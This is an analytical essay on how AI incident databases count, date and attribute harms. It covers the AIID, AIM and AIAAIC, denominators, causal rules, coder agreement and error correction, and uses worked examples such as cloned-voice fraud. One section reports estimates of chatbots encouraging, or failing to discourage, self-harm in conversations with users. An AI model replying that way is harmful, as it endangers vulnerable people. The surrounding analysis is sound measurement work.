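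The editors of the AI Incident Database know that it can be unclear how many incidents to count, and they have no clean solution. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. Journalists often merge many cases into one story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

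The OECD uses language models to make most of these decisions in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group takes the most common label. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing records with summaries most similar to the new record's, and a model checks whether any of them belong with it.

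The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. An inquest or a lawsuit a year after a death can therefore add a second incident for the same death. Duplicates also occur within the four days. In early December 2026, AIM had two records, both dated 4 December, for the same fall in the price of bitcoin. Incidents of very different scale also count equally. On the same page, one incident was an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom bank staff and police had stopped from paying a romance scammer, and another was AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

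Human curators run the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which includes controversies as well as incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the only separate figure for its size, but that figure is a count of reports, not incidents. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify each incident by cause and severity from the AIID's reports. It has no events of its own, so an analyst who added its incidents to the AIID's would count them twice.

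| Source | What one record is | Size | Who gives the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event or connected episode, with reports attached | Numbered up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 | Atherton |
| AIM | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard | About 19,660 in early December 2026 | OECD |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | More than 4,500 reports | Zhang and colleagues |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with extra labels | No events beyond the AIID's | MIT |

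The most careful merger so far gives a much smaller total. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, dropped AIM records where no harm had occurred, and grouped duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM. These are incidents, not victims, because the researchers counted an ongoing episode once.

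Incidents are also hard to date. AIID editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, then the date when harm first occurred. If neither is available, they use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication date of the main source. An alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 did not receive an incident number until 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they had both dates, the database date was later than the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days for a quarter of incidents. A count of last year's incidents will therefore keep rising for a year or more, and an analyst who needs the date of each harm will often have only the date it was reported.

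The databases also include events that an outcome registry would leave out. The AIID includes near harm, and Atherton and McGregor give an example that could have happened at the invented bank. A customer is about to send money after a cloned-voice call when a bank employee steps in. This is an AI incident, but the bank has no loss to record. The case of the man in Taiwan is similar, and AIM classed it as an incident even though the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

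### The missing background causes

Even if the editors made each record cover one victim, one loss and one date, the databases would still contain only events in which AI played a part. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in its access controls. They tell editors to leave it out because AI did not cause the leak. This rule suits a collection of AI failures, but anyone who wants to know how many data leaks are due to AI also needs the ordinary leaks it excludes.

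At the invented bank, the same rule would delete the 800 other losses. The bank could still work out its cloned-voice rate from the customer list, but not AI's share of the losses. Every remaining row would involve AI, so the share would come out as 100 per cent however many losses were deleted.

Graunt would have had the same trouble if the Bills of Mortality had listed only plague deaths. They would have shown about 16 per cent more of these deaths in 1625 than in 1603, and he would have concluded that 1625 was the worse year. He could find the plague deaths that had been recorded under other causes in 1625, and see that the two years were about equally bad, only because the Bills also counted burials from those causes.

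Shares within an AI incident database are easy to compute, but they don't measure how much of each kind of harm involves AI. For example, 27 of the 148 new AI incidents that Atherton lists (18 per cent) are scams and impersonation, but we can't infer from this what proportion of scams use AI. The figure may not even reflect how common scams are among AI harms. The same batch has a large group of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press for them, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies.

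The figures can also change a lot with the choice of sources. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures and security tests of AI agents. In its main group of records, 24 per cent involved actual harm, but the share rose to 40 per cent when the researchers left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. The researchers do not estimate failure rates because they do not know how many agents were in use.

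An outcome registry, such as the bank's fraud claims, would supply the missing rows. The analyst would match each AI incident that identifies a victim, a date and a loss to its claim, and mark that claim. The registry would add every other fraud loss, with a date for each and one row per victim. But many incident records cannot be linked to a claim. The Brazilian record has no individual victims to look up, and the near harms led to no claim. Any cloned-voice case that the press missed would stay unmarked and be counted as a background loss. It would be better to start from the registry and ask whether the fraudster used AI in each case, as the clerk at the invented bank does.

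Something close to this exists for investment fraud in the United States. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints regardless of the fraudster's method, and its 2025 figures identify those that mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues report about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that year, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the complaints (6 per cent) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $632 million of the losses (7 per cent). The AIID had 21 incidents of roughly the same harm that year, and a language model estimated that they involved between 23 and 970,166 victims.

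The 6 per cent depends on how complaints were labelled, and victims may not know that a fraudster used AI. Mengesha and colleagues think the true figure is higher. About 85 per cent of the complaints concerned cryptocurrency investment schemes, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so the share would be far larger if most of those schemes used it. The complaints are also only a small part of all fraud. Even so, the total puts some limits on the disagreement, which the 21 incidents in the AIID cannot do.

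### A way of asking the question

Mengesha and colleagues set out to use the public data as it is. They point out that incident counts can rise because people report more, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Their framework tries to separate the last two causes by estimating harm and exposure in each of two periods and comparing how fast each grows.

It begins with a question in a fixed form called SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject (the people or things at risk), O is the opportunity that exposes them to harm, R is the risk event the analyst counts, and T is the timeframe. For the invented bank, one version would be "Among customers who receive a call from a fraudster, how many lose money to a cloned voice per year?" Leaving out "who receive a call from a fraudster" changes both the population and the rate, and the format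 makes the analyst write that choice down.

The analyst then grades the evidence for harm and the evidence for exposure on a scale of four tiers. In the first tier, an authoritative source such as a crash registry gives the number directly. In the second, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate, and an incident database can supply a minimum for the harm. In the third, experts give a plausible range. In the fourth, the analyst abstains because that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The weaker of the two grades applies to the whole result.

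Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure, and the two trends place the question in one of four classes.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

The class names can mislead, because a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of people it hurts goes up, if use grows faster than safety improves. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading the class alongside the underlying numbers.

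### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case covers conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The case compares 2024 with 2025.

No one publishes the number of Americans who use chatbots each week or the number of their conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers estimated both from other data. They calculated weekly users from ChatGPT's worldwide user figures, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users in the United States, which gave about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had such conversations. The researchers applied that rate to all chatbots and estimated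 about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's published comparison of how its models respond in such conversations. It assumes that 60 per cent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October, as newer models came in. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

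Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. Harm per conversation fell by 44 per cent, from 0.60 (2.4/4) in 2024 to 0.33 (4/12) in 2025, a ratio of 0.56. Mengesha and colleagues print this ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction (3/1.7 is about 1.8), but their figures still support their conclusion that harm per conversation fell by nearly half.

They class the case as mitigating with a weight of 58.6 per cent, escalating with 9.8 per cent and unclassifiable with 31.6 per cent. To get these weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those margins. With the same margins, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of draws, rises in about 14 per cent and hardly changes in the rest. The weights are not plain probabilities,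 because a final step limits the total weight of the four classes to roughly the difference between the first two of these shares, about 69 per cent, and calls the remainder unclassifiable. Most of the 31.6 per cent is therefore a deliberate discount for conflicting draws.

Drawing harm and exposure independently is harder to justify, because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's percentages. If the number of American users were twice as high, both would double and harm per conversation would stay the same. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60 per cent. So the result depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's percentages are right and whether they hold for other companies' chatbots. Those percentages came from conversations OpenAI described as challenging, so they may overstate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The assumption about other companies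 also matters more over the two years, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 per cent to around 60 per cent.

Whether harm appears to rise or fall also depends on the timeframe. The study's inputs are 60 per cent exposure and 34 million weekly users for January 2024, and 8 per cent exposure and 243 million weekly users for December 2025. Multiplying each pair gives slightly fewer harmful conversations in the last month than in the first. The yearly totals, however, show harm rising by two-thirds, because the better models arrived late in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a reversal within a period, and this seems to be one.

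### What the databases added to the case

Mengesha and colleagues also looked for a minimum count in the AIID, using a language model to pick out matching incidents and estimate how many harms each involved. They found two incidents in 2024, with two harms in total, and twelve in 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total.

| AIID incidents matched for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 6 |
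| Reports of safety tests that drew out harmful responses | 3 |
| Composite stories about many people or chatbots | 3 |

Nearly all of the 10,014 must come from the three composites, since the other nine records would contribute only nine if each counted once. Mengesha and colleagues trace the jump to two of the composites. One is based on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That statement describes the people exposed and does not establish that a chatbot answered any of them badly. The number of users belongs in the denominator, but the model seems to have added it to the harm.

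Without the composites and the safety tests, the count goes from two people to six. The pattern in AIM was similar. Matching incidents rose nearly tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case was left in 2024 and three in 2025, with four people harmed.

Mengesha and colleagues call the database figures individually unrepresentative but consistent in direction with their main estimate. This is generous, because their own procedure requires the analyst to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AIID had two in 2024. A minimum of 10,014 would also make no difference to an estimate of 4 million.

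### Harmful replies and injured people

The study avoids the problem of background causes by counting harmful chatbot replies, which only a chatbot can give. A customer can lose money through a stolen password or a cloned voice, but a harmful chatbot reply has no competing cause, so AI's share of these events is 100 per cent by definition. A company can use the count to check whether its models are improving, without tracking what happens to people afterwards.

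The figure of 4 million conversations does not show how many people were injured because of the replies. People harm themselves for many reasons, so some of those who got a harmful reply would have come to harm anyway, and most were probably not harmed at all. Calculating the number of injuries caused by the replies would require following the people in these conversations and estimating how many would have been injured with a better reply, or with no chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis has to consider net harm, which is the harm from AI minus any harm it prevents by displacing other causes.

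An outcome registry includes the background cases but may not record exposure to AI. Death certificates, for example, cover suicides whatever the cause, but have no entry for chatbot use. To identify the people who had used a chatbot, an analyst would need to link the certificates to usage records, which the companies hold.

### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose that during the year fraudsters made 2,000 cloned-voice calls to customers of the invented bank and 400,000 fraud attempts of other kinds.

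| Invented bank | Cloned voice | Other fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 200 | 800 |
| Losses per 1,000 customers | 2 | 8 |
| Attempts | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| Losses per 1,000 attempts | 100 | 2 |

Other fraud is four times as common per customer as cloned-voice fraud, but a cloned voice is fifty times as dangerous per attempt. A bank deciding where most of the money goes would use the per-customer comparison, while a customer judging how much to worry about a particular call would want the per-attempt one. Someone who reports only one comparison can make either kind of fraud look worse, depending on which they choose.

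The choice of denominator can reverse a trend as well as a ranking. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI's centre rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, while the number of American adults online stayed at around 249 million. Complaints per online adult therefore rose by about half. But if the number of attempted frauds tripled, complaints per attempt fell by about half. Nobody knows the number of attempts, because fraudsters do not disclose the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts involving deepfakes grew faster than losses, but they judge the question unclassifiable. They prefer even a rough estimate of the number of people targeted to an easy count of everyone who could be, which seems right for measuring how dangerous the scams are.

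For chatbots, the population at risk is most naturally counted in users or conversations. If safety training halves the chance of a harmful reply in each conversation, but people come to have three times as many conversations, the average user gets 50 per cent more harmful replies. The self-harm study mixes the two units. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent refers to people active in a given week, but the study counts each of those people as one conversation. Someone who talks about suicide every night for a week may therefore count once, and a single conversation that runs over several weeks may count several times.

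Distance is the usual measure of exposure for vehicles. Reported crashes of automated vehicles in the United States rose 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven rose 3.3-fold, which implies that reported crashes per mile fell. Distance works well because exposure builds up as the vehicle moves, though the risks of driving a mile differ between a crowded city centre and an empty motorway.

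When an AI system helps people make decisions, the natural unit is the decision. For wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match, Mengesha and colleagues wanted the number of arrests that began with such a match. They could find no count of these arrests or of searches by state and local police, so they used the share of places whose police have the technology. They put this share at about 27 per cent in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2025. This measure counts a town that ran one search the same as a city that ran ten thousand. Police searches on one company's system reportedly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and it would miss most of that increase.

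The weakest denominator is the amount of news about AI. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Underline's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD talk given that January, described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. The share helps to show whether incidents are growing only because journalists write more about AI, but the amount of news doesn't measure exposure to harm. If newspapers published twice as many articles about AI companies' share prices, the incident share would fall even though the risk of harm hadn't changed.

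To estimate AI's share of a harm, the analyst needs a population in which background causes can also produce that harm. For suicide, the population should be people followed over time, like the bank's customers, and not conversations, because a count of conversations leaves out anyone who dies without ever having used a chatbot. A person's use of AI can change during the year, so someone who first talks to a chatbot on 1 June contributes five unexposed months and seven exposed ones. Counting all twelve months as exposed would make the rate among users too low, because it would include five months in which no chatbot could have harmed that person.

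## Deciding whether AI caused a recorded harm

Once the invented bank has defined its event and its population at risk, the clerk still has to label each loss with a cause. So far the clerk has written "cloned voice" whenever the fraudster used one, but other rules would give the same loss a different label.

### Four rules for one phone call

Suppose the woman who paid bail after hearing her son's cloned voice is one of the 200 victims. The fraudster got her phone number and her son's name from a customer list stolen from a retailer. A month before his call, she had hung up on a man who claimed to be her nephew but didn't use a cloned voice. Her neighbour, who was on the same list, also paid after a cloned-voice call, but he had paid an impostor who didn't use a cloned voice the year before.

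Under the loosest rule, presence, the clerk labels a loss as AI if the fraudster used an AI system at all, so both losses count. The rule requires little evidence, but it would still count both losses if the clone had been so bad that neither victim recognised the voice.

Under the but-for test, the clerk asks whether the victim would probably have lost the money without the AI system. The woman would probably have kept hers, since she saw through an ordinary impostor. The neighbour would probably have been cheated anyway, so his loss does not count as caused by AI.

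Under a third rule, material contribution, the clerk asks whether the cloned voice played a real part in the loss, even if the victim might have paid anyway. The neighbour's loss counts again if the voice helped to convince him. Someone has to decide how much help is "material", and the rule leaves open how to divide a harm among several causes.

On a death certificate, the doctor writes down the sequence of conditions that led to the death, and statisticians count the death under the condition that started the sequence, which they call the underlying cause. If a man dies of pneumonia caused by lung cancer, his death is counted under lung cancer. Under this rule, the clerk would record both frauds as "data breach", because both began with the theft of the retailer's list. AI will seldom be the underlying cause when a person starts using it partway through a crime, but it could be when a system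 misreads a scan and a doctor acts on the result.

| Rule (all figures invented) | The woman | The neighbour | Losses labelled AI, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was present | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| AI materially contributed | Yes | Yes | 160 |
| AI passes the but-for test | Yes | No | 100 |
| AI started the chain | No | No | 10 |

AI's share of the losses ranges from 1 to 20 per cent, although nobody disagrees about what happened in any of the calls.

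### The rules that databases and regulators use

In their October 2026 guide for the AIID, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use a but-for test. Editors ask whether the specific harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the AI system. The system "need not be the sole or dominant cause".

The words "in substantially the same way" make this test much easier to pass than the one in the table. Without AI, the neighbour would probably still have lost money to an impostor, but not to one with his son's voice, so an editor could reasonably include his loss. Nearly all 200 cases at the invented bank might pass on that reading. In general, the more narrowly an editor describes the harm, the more often AI is necessary for it. The bank cannot learn from a count made on this reading how many losses it would have had without cloned voices.

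Atherton and McGregor do not present the test as an investigation, and they describe an incident's title as "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, accept that the but-for question may be impossible to answer, even where reporting is mandatory. In one classification scheme used with the database, annotators handle this uncertainty by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and saving the passage they relied on. An analyst could then report a range from the number of known causes to the number of known and potential causes combined.

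The OECD's definition of an AI incident is looser. It covers events where an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and it doesn't require a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the forms that different bodies have proposed for incident reports. The OECD's form lets the reporter choose between "direct cause" and "contributing factor" and then specify details such as overreliance, deliberate misuse or human error. In practice this is close to the material-contribution rule.

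The EU's AI Act also uses "directly or indirectly" when it defines a serious incident, but adds a causal condition for reporting. *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the link with a but-for test: "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or would probably not have. The phrase "in its concrete form" narrows the harm in the same way as the AIID's wording.

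The draft covers harms that AI causes indirectly, such as when a system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. It excludes harms from wrong and unexpected use, but includes misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Voice cloning is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so the bank's cases would fall outside the duty anyway.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reported that the final guidance was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

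When these reports arrive, a raw count will show only how many links to AI are suspected, because a provider has to report even when a link is merely likely. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident (10 for a death, 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure). Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's first-stage form requires only the likely cause and leaves root causes to a final report. Analysts should therefore wait for the final reports, though even those will come from companies that investigated their own products and have an interest in the result.

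### What drug safety can lend

Drug regulators have worked with suspicions like these for decades. If a patient takes a medicine and develops a rash, the cause could be the medicine, an infection or another drug. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's programme on side effects, sorts such reports using categories called the WHO-UMC system.

| Category | Main conditions |
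|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, it fades plausibly on stopping the drug and, if a test is needed, returns on restarting |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, the event fades on stopping |
| Possible | Timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain it |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
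| Conditional | The assessor needs more data |
| Unassessable | The report is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can fill the gaps |

The best-known alternative is the questionnaire in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981). It has ten questions, with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Here are the questions, each with a rough AI counterpart and scores for the two invented victims.

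| Naranjo question | Points (yes / no) | AI counterpart | Woman | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have others conclusively reported this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Well-documented cases of the same harm | +1 | +1 |
| Did it follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Call or chat logs | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | Harm that fades when use stops | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | Harm that returns with use | 0 | 0 |
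| Could another cause explain it alone? | −1 / +2 | An ordinary impostor would have been enough | +2 | −1 |
| Did it appear with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Victim paid a caller without a cloned voice | +1 | −1 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | A recording that shows the clone | +1 | +1 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Harm that grows with hours of use | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted to similar drugs? | +1 / 0 | An earlier cloned-voice loss | 0 | 0 |
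| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | The bank's record of the transfer | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **8, probable** | **3, possible** |

The two victims' answers differ only on the questions about alternative causes and the placebo, which are the closest to the but-for test. Using the score unchanged would count one fact twice, because how each victim dealt with an ordinary impostor answers both questions. Naranjo and colleagues chose the points for drugs, and there is no reason to expect those points to suit fraud.

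The questions about stopping and restarting do not apply to a single irreversible harm. Removing the AI would not undo the fraud against the woman, and nobody can test whether someone who has died would have recovered without the chatbot. With those two questions and the ones on dose and past reactions unanswered, a fraud loss can score at most 8, which is too low for "definite". The questions about stopping and restarting make more sense for a continuing harm, such as compulsive chatbot use that eases when the person deletes the app.

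An investigator can test a diagnostic system by running the same scan through the same version as often as necessary, without harming anyone. This can confirm that the system makes the error, but not that the doctor relied on it. The investigator needs the version that was running at the time, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change a great deal while keeping its name.

Timing is easy to apply to AI but is weak evidence, since anyone who uses a chatbot every day will have used it shortly before almost anything that happens to them. A detection tool is the counterpart of the blood test, but Atherton and McGregor advise editors that its output alone may not be enough to state as fact that something is AI-generated. Alternative causes matter most but are the hardest to learn about from a news story, because a journalist writing about a cloned voice has little reason to ask whether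 the victim had fallen for ordinary frauds before.

Naranjo and colleagues showed that fixed questions help people agree. Raters agreed on 38 to 63 per cent of cases when they had only definitions of the categories, and on 83 to 92 per cent when they used the questionnaire. This doesn't show that their answers were correct, because raters who apply the same wrong weights will also agree.

### Reports too thin to judge

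Medical devices that contain AI already fall under a mandatory reporting system in the United States, through which manufacturers and hospitals send reports of malfunctions and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of these reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25 per cent). Another 148 (34 per cent) did not contain enough information to tell.

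AI's share is 25 per cent if it played no part in any of those 148 events, and 60 per cent if it played a part in all of them. Dropping the thin reports gives 108 out of 281, or 38 per cent, but this assumes that AI is as common among the thin reports as among the full ones. It might be less common if people write more when they suspect the software, or more common if a nurse cannot see what the software did.

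Even a full report can leave the cause unclear. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning, and found that most involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. If a system misreads a blurred scan, the AI was certainly involved, but the result of the but-for test depends on whether a radiologist would have read the same scan correctly.

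### Whether coders agree

If two people with the same records and the same rule choose different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

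Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. For each, they recorded the type of harm and one "primary failure mode", meaning the mechanism most directly involved. Two researchers separately coded a random sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Their agreement on a yes-or-no flag for cases where the harm might not have fully happened, measured by kappa, was 0.58. By a common convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on the failure modes as provisional.

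The disagreements were worst where two categories are hard to tell apart, such as breaking the norms of a setting and breaking its formal rules. Because those two categories hold nearly half of all incidents (398 and 227), the most uncertain boundary is also among the most important. In 112 incidents, the reports had too little detail for the coders to identify any harm to an individual child.

The researchers choose the mechanism closest to the harm as the single cause. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for death certificates, which select the start of the causal chain. For the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months with a companion chatbot, they chose misleadingly human-like design as the failure mode. They noted the lack of any routing to crisis help as a contributing failure but did not count it. They make no causal claims, and describe a failure and a harm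 that appear in the same incident as a documented association. This seems right, given that they worked from public reports.

Coders can do much better with good evidence and few categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 breakdowns of AI services into four root causes, such as infrastructure and configuration failures. Engineers used a written rulebook that they had tested and revised on a pilot batch. When they labelled 31 incidents again, kappa was 0.89, although with so few incidents the true figure could be as low as 0.75. The engineers were explaining why a service broke down, a far narrower question than why a child died.

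Language models now do much of the coding of AI incidents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used an ensemble of models to decide whether AI incidents involved people relying too much on AI. One researcher also coded 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The models and the researcher each found overreliance in 37 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on only 26 of the positive cases.

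| | Researcher: overreliance | Researcher: not |
|---|---|---|
| **Models: overreliance** | 26 | 11 |
| **Models: not** | 11 | 52 |

They agreed on 78 of the 100 cases, and chance alone would produce agreement on about 53, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.53. The totals match only because 11 mistakes in one direction cancelled 11 in the other. Someone who compared the totals would have thought the models perfect. (The paper also describes the sample as half positive by the models' own labels, which does not fit the 37 per cent.)

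Other tests have given broadly similar results. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimates from spot checks that the classifier behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker gave about a fifth of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model's labels for the work tasks involved in each incident reached "substantial" agreement but fell short of the reference level the researchers had set. When Mengesha and colleagues had a model pick out incidents with vehicle injuries, it agreed with the human coders (average kappa 0.69) more closely than they agreed with each other (0.56). That check was small, and its result reflects how loosely people apply such rules as much as how well the model does.

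Agreement among several models does not guarantee a correct label either. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to label 6,639 incidents and treated their consensus as a sign of confidence. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The study also rates its measurements as weaker for the 342 incidents that came from news summaries, the kind of record that AI incident databases mostly hold.

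These tests compared the labels of readers who had the same incomplete story, so they did not measure whether AI caused the harm. High agreement is necessary for a usable cause label, but it does not make up for facts that the reporter left out.

### Correcting a count for wrong labels

If the bank knew how often its coders were wrong, it could correct their total. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 losses are AI losses under the bank's chosen rule, and that the coders catch 80 per cent of them but wrongly label 10 per cent of the other 800 as AI. They report 160 + 80 = 240 AI losses, a third of which are wrong. The estimated cloned-voice rate would be 2.4 per 1,000 person-years instead of 2.

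The wrong labels have such a large effect because other losses outnumber those caused by AI four to one. If AI had caused only 20 of the 1,000 losses, the same coders would correctly attribute 16 losses to AI and wrongly attribute 98. When AI harm is rare, a coder who is right about ordinary fraud nine times out of ten can therefore produce a list of AI harms that is mostly false.

To correct the count, write N for all losses, A for the true AI losses, R for the reported ones, s for the share of AI losses that the coders catch, and f for the share of other losses that they wrongly label as AI. The reported number is then

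R = sA + f(N − A),

and solving for A gives

A = (R − fN) / (s − f).

With the right error rates, this is (240 − 100) / 0.7 = 200. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how many people have a disease when the screening test is imperfect. The next table applies the formula to the same 240 reported losses, but with error rates that the bank has misjudged.

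| Share of AI losses caught (s) | Share of others mislabelled (f) | Corrected number of AI losses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 10% (true) | 200 |
| 70% | 10% | 233 |
| 90% | 10% | 175 |
| 80% | 5% | 253 |
| 80% | 15% | 138 |
| 80% | 20% | 67 |
| 80% | 25% | −18 |

If the bank believes that f is 5 per cent, its corrected figure of 253 is further from the truth than the uncorrected 240. A small error in f changes the corrected figure four times as much as the same error in s, again because of the 800. The bank can tell from the negative number in the last row that its error rates cannot be right, but nothing in the row with 138 looks wrong.

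The bank could estimate f by thoroughly investigating 100 of the ordinary losses, using call recordings and interviews. If the coders had labelled 10 of them as AI, the estimate would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.5 to 17.4 per cent. Even if s were known exactly, the corrected number of AI losses could then be anywhere from 105 to 248. A bigger audit would narrow this range, but the bank can't save money by using another bank's error rates, because the other bank's coders may use a different rule or have worse records.

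Error rates can also change over time. If the coders caught half of the AI losses last year and 80 per cent this year, with f at 10 per cent in both years, better coding alone would raise the reported number by a third, from 180 to 240, while the true number stayed at 200.

The editors of an AI incident database cannot use the formula because the database doesn't record the other losses, so they have neither N nor a sample from which to estimate f. They can recheck the incidents they included and remove mistakes, but they can't work out how many they missed.

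### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The errors described so far were honest, but employers explaining job cuts may also choose a cause for how it sounds. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts by the reason employers give. Employers announced 1,206,374 cuts in 2025 and attributed 54,836 of them (4.5 per cent) to AI, compared with 16,989 in 2023 and 2024 combined. In January 2026, they attributed 7,624 of 108,435 cuts (7 per cent) to AI.

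A company that cuts jobs because of weak sales can blame AI to present the cuts to investors as efficiency rather than bad news. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has said that the market appears to reward companies that mention AI. An employer that fears anger from its staff or from politicians may instead prefer to write "restructuring" even when AI was the cause.

The firm counts cuts for every reason, so we can try Graunt's test for relabelling on its figures. The older heading closest to AI is "technological update".

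| 2025, running total to the end of | Technological update | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20,219 | 75 | 20,294 |
| July | 20,219 | 10,375 | 30,594 |
| September | 20,219 | 17,375 | 37,594 |

In the first half of the year, employers cited technological updates as the reason for job cuts and hardly ever cited AI. After June they stopped citing technological updates and cited AI instead. This looks at least partly like a change of wording, as with livergrown and rickets. But total cuts under the two headings also rose, from about 10,000 a quarter in the first half to 17,300 in the third quarter, so a switch from one heading to the other cannot explain the whole increase in cuts attributed to AI.

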